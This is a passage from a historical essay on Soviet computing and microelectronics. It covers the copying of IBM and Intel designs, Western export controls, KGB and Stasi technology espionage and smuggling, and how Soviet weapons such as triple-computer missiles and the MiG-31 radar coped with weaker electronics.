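The Poles also used better circuit boards and replaced magnetic core memory with memory chips, so the processor chips do not explain the whole difference in size. But all three computers had IBM's architecture, so copying it cannot explain why the Soviet ones were so much bulkier. Przhijalkovskiy complained that Soviet officials kept arguing about architecture when they should have been worrying about how to make chips.

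### Zelenograd and the first copied chips

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, helped found the Soviet chip industry. They fled to the Soviet bloc and later ran a design bureau in Leningrad under the names Joseph Berg and Philip Staros. In 1962 they showed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a small computer they had designed, and he backed their plan for a city devoted to microelectronics, which the government built at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. Sarant became one of the managers of its research centre but lost the post after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Galeev and Sastry credit the pair with rare breakthroughs and note that the Soviet Union hardly ever gained foreign experts like them.

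Soviet engineers began copying chips at about the same time. Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, told Malin and other engineers to copy it, according to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025).

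Later copies included the K580, a version of Intel's 8080 microprocessor. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and the CIA dated the K580 to 1978. By the CIA's dates, the Soviet copy of an AMD processor came six years after the original, and the copy of a Motorola design came seven years after.

The CIA noted that Soviet engineers adapted American designs to their own production methods. They often split a processor across several simpler chips, apparently because their factories struggled to make complicated ones. They did this even with types of circuit for which Western firms thought it wasteful. They could also design chips themselves. An American company examined a Soviet processor called the K587 in 1978, and the CIA took the results as evidence of original design.

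### How engineers copy a chip

To copy a chip, engineers dissolve its casing with acid and photograph the surface through a microscope. They etch away the top layer, photograph the one below and continue down to the silicon. They fit the photographs together and trace the wires and transistors to draw a circuit diagram. They also test working samples to learn how fast signals must travel and how the chip behaves in cases that are hard to predict from the diagram.

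Since the photographs do not reveal the original factory's process, engineers copying a chip have to redraw the circuit to suit their own machinery, make new stencils and run trial batches until enough of the chips work. In the early 1980s the Soviets obtained and copied an American memory-chip tester. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, copying it saved them several hundred man-years of development, and the original could also help them reverse engineer Western chips.

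Tracing a chip took much more work as transistor counts rose. Intel's 8080 had about 5,000 transistors, its 8086 of 1978 had 29,000, and its 80386 of 1985 had 275,000. If one engineer could trace 100 transistors a day, the 8080 would take 50 working days and the 80386 about 11 years. A larger team or a computer could shorten this, and repeated patterns need tracing only once. Production could still take longer than tracing. A factory might copy a simple chip in a year if it already had the right manufacturing process, but need four years or more if it had to develop a new process.

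### The arithmetic of copying

The lag of a copied chip is the sum of three delays:

lag = time to obtain a sample + time to decode and adapt it + time to start production

If these take one, two and two years, and a new generation arrives every three years, the original is out of date by the time the copy goes on sale.

The lag can also grow. Suppose a team needs four years to copy each generation and finishes one before starting the next, while a new generation still arrives every three years. The first copy is four years late. The team then starts on the second generation a year after it came out and finishes five years behind. The third copy is six years late. In general, if copying takes C years and a new generation arrives every G years, the lag for generation n is:

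lag = C + (n − 1) × (C − G)

The copier can avoid this build-up by skipping a generation or running several teams at once. Soviet planners partly did this with Ryad. In July 1972, while factories were still preparing the first series, the chief designers discussed a second one based on IBM's System/370, which had reached customers in 1971. The second-series computers passed their official tests in 1976–78. The lag stayed at seven to eight years, and most of it arose after the Soviet bloc had chosen what to copy.

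A country that designs its own chips avoids this minimum lag, but that helps only if its designers and factories can work faster than the copiers.

### Bulgaria and East Germany

Ryad became a joint programme of the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies in 1968–69. Bulgaria's deputy prime minister, Ivan Popov, pushed hard for it. Bulgaria began building 14 factories for computers, memory devices and other equipment, hoping to export large quantities to the Soviet Union. It sold its partners disk and tape drives as well as complete computers.

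Some allies did not want to follow IBM, and Hungary and Czechoslovakia insisted on making some computers that were incompatible with the rest. The partners had no agreed exchange rates, so they haggled over prices, and Moscow sometimes pressed them to settle. Przhijalkovskiy says teams from different countries worked well when they could divide up a project, but mostly failed when they had to work in the same place.

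East Germany made some of the larger Ryad models and sold the Soviet Union about a hundred a year. It also spent billions of marks on chips and smuggled in Western equipment to make them. In September 1988 the state company Carl Zeiss Jena gave the country's leader, Erich Honecker, samples of a memory chip that held a megabit, or about a million bits. Japan's Toshiba had been mass-producing megabit chips for about two years. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990 before it could make them in large numbers, so the short lag in samples is weak evidence of what its factories could do.

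### Did the embargo cause the copying?

The Soviets were able to buy some Western computers despite the embargo. Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, reports that ICL sold them four of its System 4 computers for nearly $5.7 million. By 1967 IBM had sold older models to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Ordinary Soviet bookshops stocked translated IBM manuals.

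The Soviets could not afford to import computers on the scale they wanted. Soviet and Bulgarian factories built 1,025 Ryad computers by the end of 1975. Importing that many would have cost roughly $1.5 billion at the average price of the ICL machines, about $1.4 million each. The government had not even found the currency for a European licence. It would still have had to make most of its computers at home without an embargo.

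Officials said they chose IBM because it offered compatibility and ready-made software and would save time. In the January 1967 debate, the embargo counted against copying, since engineers could not rely on getting IBM's documents. The commission settled on IBM's architecture that month, so the American decision later in 1967 to license some computer production lines in Eastern Europe can hardly have prompted the choice, although Cappiello's account implies that it did.

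The embargo affected how the Soviets copied Western computers. In 1975–76 IBM's representatives discussed cooperation with the Ministry of Radio Industry, but Washington did not approve it, and the talks ended after the invasion of Afghanistan. Without the controls, the Ryad computers might have been built under licence with IBM's help. Cappiello also cites the economist Kazimierz Poznanski, who thought Moscow wanted its allies in the programme partly because they could buy Western technology that it could not.

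For chips, the controls gave the Soviets a stronger reason to copy, because CoCom restricted many of the best chips and the machines for making them. But the Soviet military also forbade computer designers to use any foreign component that had no Soviet equivalent, and the main objection to Poland's ES-1032 was based on this rule. The military would therefore have wanted copies of foreign chips even if it could have bought the originals freely.

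### Trap or shortcut?

The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying guaranteed that the Soviet Union would stay behind, because by the time Soviet engineers had copied an American chip, American companies were making newer ones. The time copying took supports his argument in the case of chips, especially as designs became harder to decode.

The CIA considered copying IBM mainframes a low-risk choice that saved the Soviets much of the cost of developing computers and software. Japan's Fujitsu and Hitachi also made IBM-compatible computers. By 1984 their machines used advanced chips that Soviet factories could not yet mass-produce. Przhijalkovskiy says the lack of such chips wrecked half of the third Ryad programme. Following IBM clearly did not make the Japanese companies fall behind, though they could buy Western equipment and had to compete for customers.

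Miller's argument also requires that Soviet designers would have done better on their own. Lebedev's institute continued with its own designs, including the Elbrus, and these were late too. Original chips would have been made in the same factories as the copies, with the same impure materials and unreliable machinery. Copying probably cost the country some of its best designers, including Rameev, but better circuit designs would not have fixed the problems in those factories.

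## Soviet espionage and smuggling of controlled technology

Soviet engineers needed a sample or the plans before they could copy a Western chip or machine. In a September 1985 paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense described two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. One gathered documents and single examples of equipment for engineers to study. The other bought production machinery in quantity, often illegally, for factories to use.

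| | VPK programme | Trade diversion programme |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Documents, samples and test equipment | Production machinery, computers and materials |
| Purpose | Designing better weapons and manufacturing equipment | Raising factory output |
| Main collectors | KGB, GRU (military intelligence) and East European intelligence services | Soviet trade officials, intelligence officers and hired Western traders |
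| Estimated scale | 6,000–10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year | More than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment in about ten years |

### The VPK's lists

The VPK, or Military-Industrial Commission, brought together the ministers responsible for Soviet weapons production. Design bureaus in 12 industries told it which Western technology they wanted. The commission turned these requests into a list of "requirements", gave each a priority and a budget, and divided the work among the KGB and other collectors. In the mid-1970s, for example, it assigned the KGB to get technical documents on IBM's System/370 for the ministry that was building the Ryad computers. It approved more than 200,000 rubles for research documents on American missile defence.

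Directorate T was the KGB unit responsible for stealing Western technology. Weiss, an economist on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, writes in *Duping the Soviets* that the Soviet leadership created it in 1970. It had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad in sections known as Line X. Many were trained scientists who posed as embassy science attachés or trade officials. The GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected scientific information among other duties. It probably met more collection requirements than the KGB in several important fields, including missiles, radars and large computers.

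The intelligence services of Poland, East Germany and other Soviet allies also collected technology for Moscow, often in return for economic concessions. They may have been more successful in the United States than the Soviet services, partly because Americans saw them as less of a threat and restricted their travel less.

Some Soviet collection of American technology was legal. Weiss recalls that leading figures in the Soviet computer and electronics industry once got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

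About 90 percent of the documents that reached Moscow were unclassified. In aerospace, the most important unclassified source was NASA, whose reports helped the Soviets develop a space shuttle very similar to the American one. CoCom could do little about papers that anyone could order from a government clearing house.

### What the figures add up to

From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements for foreign technology. A 1987 National Academies panel said this was half the total. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said they at least partly met about a third of the requirements each year, while Weiss wrote that Line X, the KGB's technology collection arm, fulfilled two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements.

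These figures may be compatible, because unmet requirements could have stayed on the list from year to year. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requirements each year, they would have met 56 percent of the original list after two years and 70 percent after three. Weiss may also have been describing the KGB alone.

The number of requirements grew by about 15 percent a year, enough to double in five years. But the number that collectors met each year rose by only about 50 percent from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. If both figures are right, Soviet demand grew faster than collectors could meet it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the unmet requirements strongly suggested that export controls and other Western security measures had some effect. Designers may also have asked for more than they needed, as Soviet managers often did with ordinary supplies.

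The panel's statement that about 70 percent of the acquired items were under export controls is misleading. The 1985 paper's figure covered only the items that the Soviets considered most significant, and it included classified material. It cannot be true of everything they acquired, because if 10 percent of documents were classified and 10 to 20 percent of the rest were under company or government restrictions, at most 28 percent of all documents were restricted.

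Soviet ministries reported that Western technology saved them 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. The VPK had about half a billion rubles a year to spend on Western documents and samples, or 2.5 billion over the same period. It may not have spent the full amount, and the reported savings excluded capital costs and the value of better weapons. But the figures do not show that the programme paid for itself through research savings alone.

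### The Farewell documents

Most of these statistics came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer and KGB colonel who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected. He had served in Paris in the 1960s, where, according to Oleson (2024), a French contact named Prévost helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials. In 1981 he began giving secrets to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 KGB documents and the names of more than 200 Line X officers. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981.

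The KGB executed Vetrov in 1983 after his arrest for a stabbing led to the discovery of his spying. Accounts of the stabbing differ. Weiss says Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in about January 1982, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) says he killed a passer-by that November.

The 1987 panel advised caution about the documents because Soviet officials had reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors. American officials also chose which figures to publish while they were campaigning for tighter controls. A former National Security Council official recalled that the FBI thought Washington was overstating the losses. Mitterrand came to suspect that the CIA had planted Vetrov to test him, though Weiss says he was mistaken.

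The Soviet reports were secret and written for Soviet readers, so they were not meant to impress or frighten the West. They also recorded many failures. Their counts of documents and requirements are probably more reliable than their estimates of the time and money saved, which depended on guessing how Soviet engineers would have managed without help.

### The F-18's radar

The Soviets considered American documents on the F-18 fighter's radar among their best acquisitions. The F-18 could find and attack aircraft flying below it, which is difficult because the ground reflects a much stronger signal than the target does. The target's motion gives its echo a slightly different frequency from the ground's, so the radar's computer splits the signal into its frequencies, using a calculation called a fast Fourier transform, and filters out those from the ground.

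Soviet engineers based the radars in their newest fighters on the documents. They adopted the American calculations and component design methods, and they began work on equipment to counter the F-18's radar. Soviet officials estimated that the documents had saved about five years and over a thousand man-years of research, which would have cost about $55 million in the United States.

The Soviets estimated that stolen technology had saved five years of development time on their fighters, which does not mean that the fighters entered service five years earlier. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought that stolen technology had let the Soviets field more capable weapons, but that the time they needed to field them had stayed about the same.

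William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, sold American radar secrets to Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. Like other classified weapons technology, these secrets could have been protected only by better security at defence contractors and more successful counterintelligence, not by CoCom or freer trade.

### How smugglers supplied the chip factories

A chip factory needed dozens of machines, not just the single sample that a design bureau could learn from. In one year in the early 1970s, the Soviets illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow rods of pure silicon, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which add trace elements to it. They also acquired 10 mask aligners, which line up the stencil for each layer of a chip. The next year they acquired another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces.

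By the early 1980s the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. This figure includes machines that Western export controls did not cover, so it overstates the amount smuggled. The Soviets also bought finished chips through trading companies, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how dummy companies in the West bought equipment and shipped it from country to country to hide where it was going. By 1985 American officials had identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that had helped divert controlled technology.

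The Soviet Union left much of the smuggling to independent traders. A trader would often agree a contract in Moscow, where Western police could not watch. He then set up front companies, ordered the goods, falsified the paperwork, arranged delivery and sometimes installed the machines. The Soviets usually paid through a bank letter of credit and otherwise took little part, so if customs officers caught the trader, there might be no Soviet spy to expel.

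Richard Mueller, a West German, was the best known of these traders. At one point he had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven VAXes, powerful computers made by the American company Digital Equipment. Engineers could use them to design chips.

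Mueller's front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the VAX computers in the United States and sent them towards the Soviet Union. Swedish and West German customs seized much of the shipment, but some got through. In the CIA's *Technology for Peace* (1984), the agency's director, William Casey, wrote that Mueller's firms and others like them had smuggled much larger quantities.

American officials credited smuggled equipment with narrowing the gap between Soviet and American chips, but the evidence on the gap does not clearly support them. In 1987 the CIA still thought American equipment would greatly raise Soviet chip output. After more than a decade of smuggling, the Soviets evidently still lacked enough good machines or could not properly use the ones they had.

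### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Toshiba Machine knew its customer was Soviet, so it needed no front company. In late 1983 and early 1984 it delivered several large milling machines, for which the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the computer controls. The machines could cut along nine axes, which made them suitable for shaping the complex curves of submarine propellers.

As a submarine's propeller turns, the pressure behind its blades drops, and bubbles form and collapse with a sound that another submarine can hear from far away. A more accurately shaped blade can turn faster before bubbles form.

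A later National Academies panel reviewed intelligence up to the end of 1990. It reported in *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* that the Soviets used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, which substantially reduced the American ability to track Soviet submarines and warships. The panel called the case perhaps the most damaging illegal sale of the 1980s.

The machines may not have made so much difference. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived, and the Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was quieter than its predecessors. Engines, gears and pumps make noise as well as propellers, and Soviet agents had separately obtained Western instruments for analysing submarine sounds. The American sailor John Walker, who sold the Soviets naval secrets for nearly two decades until 1985, may have taught them how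 easily the US Navy could hear their submarines.

The panel did not say how much quieter the new propellers were. The machines probably made good propellers easier to produce in quantity, so they were a clear example of keystone equipment. But this does not show that they accounted for most of the quieting of the Soviet fleet.

The sale also led Congress to toughen the penalties. Under a 1988 trade law, companies convicted of selling CoCom-controlled goods to a forbidden country lost the right to export to the United States for two to five years.

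### What spying did for East German industry

The best measurement of the value of stolen technology comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), the economists Glitz and Meyersson used a database from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. It listed 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each.

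The records show that the spies worked closely with industry. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a sample in June 1988, about three months before Zeiss presented its own chip to Honecker.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. Two-thirds of the items related to computers, electronics and office equipment. They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which measures how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether East German sectors that received more information, relative to their output, gained on their West German counterparts over the next three years. They allowed for patents, the size of the original gap, lasting differences between sectors and events that affected every sector in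 the same year.

The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that the government was already favouring, so the economists looked separately at informants who were already working in 1970, before any later change in priorities, and at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both checks suggested an effect at least as large as the main estimate. East German spying had no clear connection with the productivity of 18 other developed countries relative to West Germany's, as expected if the stolen information helped only East Germany.

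In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain from spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year. According to the paper's 2017 draft, East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, so a 13.3 percent reduction would have lowered that to about 30 percent.

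The draft's estimate of the effect was only about 6 percent, so the exact size is uncertain. In computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, the draft put West German productivity at 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without spying, it would have been about 6.6 times by 1989, so theft kept East Germany from falling much further behind but did not stop the gap from widening.

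Most of the benefit of spying came from a few items that the Stasi had rated very valuable. Spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to West German levels, the same pattern that Gustafson found in legal Soviet purchases. Sectors that received more stolen information later produced fewer patent applications, which suggests that spying partly replaced East Germany's own research.

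In *Out of Sight*, the historian Zatlin is more sceptical. He uses the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to challenge the Stasi's reputation for successful and economically useful espionage. He describes the agency wasting considerable time and resources. His account and the statistics could both be right, since a few excellent finds could outweigh a lot of wasted effort.

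Glitz and Meyersson's result on East German espionage may not apply to the Soviet Union. East German spies could work more easily in their main target country because they spoke its language, and the study measured industrial productivity, not the quality of weapons.

### Faulty goods and the pipeline story

Vetrov's documents included lists of the technology Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to Casey that the CIA supply some of it, in versions that would look genuine but later fail. Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything else their spies had collected.

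Casey and Reagan agreed to a plan to pass altered products to Soviet collectors. According to Weiss, the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department carried it out with help from American companies. He says that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that a gas pipeline received flawed turbines, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

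Weiss claimed that the Soviets never detected the operation. He was well placed to know what the Americans had sent, but less so to know how much harm it did. He had also proposed the plan, so he had an interest in its success.

The American journalist William Safire gave a more dramatic version in a column reprinted in the Taipei Times (2004), which said the sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Safire credited Weiss with the scheme, but Weiss's account mentions only the flawed turbines. Weiss might have left out the explosion because it was still secret, but the omission is a good reason to doubt Safire's story.

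The documents also helped Western governments find Soviet spies. In 1983 alone, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials. Weiss says Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 intelligence officers and their sources. His claim that Soviet technology collection never recovered is probably too strong, because the later National Academies panel found that the collection effort had continued unabated in the late 1980s.

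### Did theft make up for the embargo?

Theft only partly made up for the embargo, and it helped weapons designers more than factories. Stolen plans could show a designer which approach worked and save him years of failed experiments, but they could not provide pure materials, reliable suppliers or workers who knew how to run a chip plant.

According to the later National Academies panel, the Defense Department rated the United States ahead in 15 of 20 militarily important technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. The Soviets had moved ahead in two, but the overall American advantage had grown. These broad ratings suggest that theft was at best slowing the Soviet decline. The 1987 panel noted that intelligence analysts could rarely say with much confidence that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development.

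### Did the embargo cause the theft?

Soviet technical spying began before CoCom. Soviet agents collected industrial secrets in Germany in the 1920s and stole plans for the atomic bomb during the Second World War. According to the CIA, Moscow had given high priority to acquiring Western military technology since at least the 1930s.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that tighter controls prompted the KGB's campaign. Directorate T was created in 1970, four years before Nixon placed the restrictions on computer exports that Safire presented as the cause. The West began selling much more to the Soviet Union just after the directorate was created, and détente then gave its officers more chances to visit Western companies.

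Glitz and Meyersson describe East German industrial espionage as largely a response to the embargo. The number of items reaching the Stasi fell during most of the 1970s, began to rise after 1979 and peaked at 15,658 in 1988. This fits the tightening of controls, but East Germany was also spending heavily on its own chip industry in those years and would have wanted more information anyway. If spying had mainly replaced goods that East Germany could not buy, it should have helped more in industries where imports were scarcer, but Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it did.

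The embargo explains the smuggling of production equipment much better. After governments restricted silicon sales, for example, Soviet buyers turned to illegal suppliers. If they had been free to order furnaces and computers from the manufacturers, they would have had little reason to pay smugglers like Mueller.

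## How Soviet weapons worked with weaker electronics

Soviet computers and chips were several years behind American ones, and spies and smugglers only partly made up the difference. But when American officials compared the two sides' weapons, they found a smaller gap than in the underlying technologies.

### The Pentagon's 20 technologies

Each year the Pentagon listed 20 basic technologies that could greatly improve weapons over the next 10 to 20 years, and rated the two countries in each. The CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) includes this version of the ratings:

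| Rating | Technologies |
|---|---|
| United States ahead (15) | Computers and software, microelectronics, signal processing, radar, electro-optical sensors, telecommunications, guidance and navigation, submarine detection, stealth, optics, robotics, production methods, propulsion, materials, life sciences |
| Level (3) | Directed energy (lasers), mobile power sources, fluid dynamics |
| Soviet Union ahead (2) | Conventional warheads, nuclear warheads |

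Other versions gave slightly different totals. The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'* reported in April 1986 that the United States was ahead in 14 technologies and level with the Soviet Union in six. The newspaper's *Soviet scientists chip away at US arms lead* reported that in 1984 the Pentagon thought the American lead was growing in computers and software but shrinking in microelectronics.

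The list gave life sciences the same weight as computers, and it covered only technologies that were ready to go into new weapons. In a statement to Congress, the Department of Defense (1985) separately compared weapons already in service. It rated the two countries roughly level in strategic and land forces, and put the United States ahead in air forces, naval forces and command systems. These ratings left out numbers, training and tactics.

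Arthur Alexander, a RAND specialist on the Soviet military, told The Christian Science Monitor that the gap between Soviet and American weapons was smaller than the gap in the underlying technologies. Critics warned that Pentagon officials tended to be alarmist when their budget was under threat. But the National Academies panel, which wanted narrower controls, also found that many Soviet weapons in the field were as modern as Western ones.

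### Why weapons lagged less than chips

One reason was that Western weapons often did not contain the best Western electronics, as the National Academies panel noted. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988), Robert Everett, chairman of the Defense Science Board, said the two countries differed greatly in their commercial sectors but less in their military ones. He said the American military sector was also a centrally planned economy, with some of the same burdens.

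Soviet forces also updated their weapons more often. A secret 1983 estimate, summarized in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West's overall and 5 to 15 years behind in computing. But it estimated that the Soviets got computer technology into deployed weapons an average of six years faster than the United States.

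According to the Department of Defense, a major new Soviet weapon took 8 to 15 years to develop, about as long as an American one. This estimate seems to conflict with the Heritage Foundation's claim that the Soviets needed half the time. Soviet managers froze most of a weapon's critical technologies when development began, which helped them deliver it on schedule. They then kept improving it, and upgrading one or a few subsystems generally took less than five years.

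More frequent upgrades could make up for less advanced technology. In a hypothetical case, suppose Soviet engineers replace the computer in a type of weapon every 8 years and American engineers every 20. On average, the Soviet computer is 4 years old and the American one is 10, a six-year advantage for the Soviets. If Soviet technology is five years behind, the Soviet computer matches what an American factory could have made nine years ago, so it is slightly more advanced than the American computer it faces.

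The National Intelligence Council estimated that the Soviets were 10 years behind in software and 15 in peripherals such as disks. A six-year advantage would not make up for either lag, so weapons that depended on these technologies would still be well behind.

### First call on parts, and simpler jobs for them

Weapons designers could take the best components Soviet industry made. A decision by the top leadership to develop a weapon had the force of law, and any organisation in the country could be ordered to help. The military had its own quality control and higher standards for chips, according to a leading Soviet computer designer interviewed by Gerovitch (2014). In 1977 a factory was building a military version of the Nairi-4 minicomputer with gold contacts. The CIA thought the Soviets had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few, while civilian users and Eastern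 European allies went short.

Soviet designers also limited how much computing their weapons needed. They tended to avoid the complex, multi-mission weapons that American forces often preferred. An aircraft that only intercepts bombers needs less software than one that also attacks ground targets. But the armed forces then needed more types of weapon to do the same work, which could raise the total cost.

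Soviet designers sometimes did without a computer. In the early 1960s, according to the website Computing in the Soviet Space Program, no Soviet organisation could meet the specification for a computer on the Soyuz spacecraft, and engineers initially designed the craft without one.

Other designers built computers for a single task, so they could leave out circuits it did not need. One such computer, the Argon-11S, guided a spacecraft around the Moon and back. Engineers at Khartron, a design organisation in Kharkiv, stored programs for onboard computers by threading wires through magnetic cores, so changing a program meant rewiring the memory. They later found a way to correct programs at any stage from pre-flight tests to orbit.

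Magnetic core memory, an older technology, also had military advantages. It kept its contents when the power failed, unlike many memory chips, and manufacturers could make versions that withstood nuclear radiation. American forces were moving to memory chips by the mid-1980s but kept older types of memory as a backup in critical equipment. Core memory's main drawbacks were cost, bulk and power consumption, which mattered less in a ground station than in a small missile.

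### Three computers on one missile

The Soviet Union first flight-tested a rocket with an onboard computer in 1971, according to Malinovsky (2007). Ten years earlier, the American Minuteman missile had flown with one. The 1969 specification for the missile that NATO called the SS-18 already required digital flight control, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *R-36M missile*. Khartron was one of three Soviet organisations that developed guidance systems for rockets and spacecraft. In *Khartron*, Krivonosov describes his work there as chief designer of onboard computers.

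After working with the first computers, Khartron's engineers concluded that they needed better ways to make them reliable. Soviet designers put three computers on each intercontinental missile. In a simple version of this arrangement, all three receive the same measurements and calculate the same steering commands. A voting circuit compares the results and passes on whichever answer at least two of them give, so one computer can fail without affecting the flight.

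If each computer has a probability p of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three fail with probability p³. The chance of losing the whole system is therefore:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each computer fails in 5 percent of flights, the three together fail in about 0.7 percent, so three mediocre computers are as reliable as one that fails about one-seventh as often.

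Designers could reduce the risk further by dividing each computer into stages and voting after every stage. The system could then survive two computers failing during the same flight, as long as they failed at different stages. The Argon-16, a computer for spacecraft and space stations, had eight levels of voting, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. If the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over eight stages and the voting circuits never fail, the chance of losing the system falls to about 0.1 percent.

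The CIA reported in 1985 that individual computers had failed during Soviet missile tests, but that the onboard computer system as a whole had not caused any test failure. Soviet missiles carried more than one computer, while the US Minuteman and MX missiles each used only one. The agency attributed this difference to less reliable Soviet components and weaker quality control.

This is good evidence that redundancy worked, although the CIA did not say how many tests or computer failures there were. Voting cannot correct a programming mistake that all three computers share. American contractors were also adopting triple computers for the F-16's flight controls and for navigation satellites, so redundancy was not only a remedy for bad parts.

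These methods suited missile guidance because the computer had to solve a known set of equations for a few minutes, and a large missile could carry the extra weight. A much faster computer would have done little to correct gyroscope errors, so weak chips limited accuracy less than the bearings at issue in the dispute over American grinding machines.

### Radar on the MiG-31 and the S-300

The MiG-31, an interceptor that entered service in the early 1980s, was the first fighter with a phased-array radar. An ordinary radar turns its antenna to look in a new direction. A phased array has many small elements and steers its beam by slightly shifting the timing of the signal at each one. The shift between neighbouring elements, measured as a fraction of a full wave, is:

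shift = (d × sin θ) / λ

Here d is the distance between the elements, θ is the angle of the beam and λ is the wavelength. If the elements are 1.5 centimetres apart and the wavelength is 3 centimetres, pointing the beam 30 degrees to one side requires a shift of a quarter of a wave between neighbouring elements. The radar can change these shifts almost instantly, so it can switch between several targets without moving the antenna.

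The Department of Defense thought the MiG-31 would be better than earlier Soviet interceptors at attacking low-flying aircraft and cruise missiles. Other new Soviet fighters had radars that drew on the stolen F-18 documents.

The Soviets could build an advanced radar without matching American computers. The National Intelligence Council estimated that they were ahead in some components for very short radio waves, while the United States made more use of digital techniques. Soviet engineers also processed signals with analog and optical methods, which the Council's analysts thought might partly offset the Soviet weakness in digital computing.

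In 1983, production limits and technical problems were disrupting the manufacture of the MiG-31 interceptor, the T-72 tank, the Backfire bomber and the Typhoon submarine. Electronics cannot have been the only cause, since a tank contained much less electronic equipment than an interceptor.

The S-300 air defence system, which NATO called the SA-10, kept most of its computing on the ground, so the missile itself could be fairly simple. Its phased-array radar tracked the target and the missile, a ground computer worked out the course, and the earliest missiles received steering commands by radio. A later version was mobile, which made it harder to destroy. *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, a 1985 *Fortune* article by Gannes, reported that neither side had a technological lead in surface-to-air missiles or tanks.

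### Computers for missile defence

Defence against ballistic missiles needed far more computing, because the computer had to follow many objects at once, distinguish warheads from debris and decoys, and direct interceptors within minutes. Émigrés often mentioned missile defence as a use for the Elbrus computers from Sergei Lebedev's old institute.

A Soviet brochure listed these speeds for the Elbrus-1, which the CIA considered quite optimistic:

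| Processors | Million operations per second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 12.0 |

The CIA had not heard of any Elbrus-1 computer with more than two processors. At the advertised speeds, a two-processor machine had a quarter of the full version's power. The Elbrus-2 was supposed to exceed 100 million operations a second, but a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that none had yet been produced.

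Suppose that following one object takes 20,000 operations and the computer must repeat the calculation ten times a second. An Elbrus-1 could follow 15 objects with two processors and 60 with ten, while an Elbrus-2 could follow 500. A defence that can follow 15 objects might stop an accidental launch, but a large attack with decoys would overwhelm it.

The processors in Mikhail Kartsev's M-10 worked in step. Those in an Elbrus each worked at their own pace, so the operating system had to track which were free and assign them new tasks. The M-10's design needed much less management but wasted time when a problem did not divide neatly between the processors. Kartsev gave the M-10's average speed as over 5 million operations a second and said that up to seven machines could work together, which would give about 35 million operations a second at best.

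Soviet computers needed better disks as well as faster processors, because they also had to read and store data. Western engineers thought that Soviet disks would severely limit any computer running above about 5 million operations a second. The CIA believed that poor disks were already slowing or ruling out many uses of the Elbrus-1.

The Soviets still operated a missile defence around Moscow and were building a second layer for it. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so they did not have to hit their targets. But the official who circulated the CIA's copy of the 1986 ratings thought the Soviets could not compete with the United States in building a defence in space. The Soviets were level with the Americans in lasers and power sources but far behind in computers and sensors.

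### Where the workarounds failed

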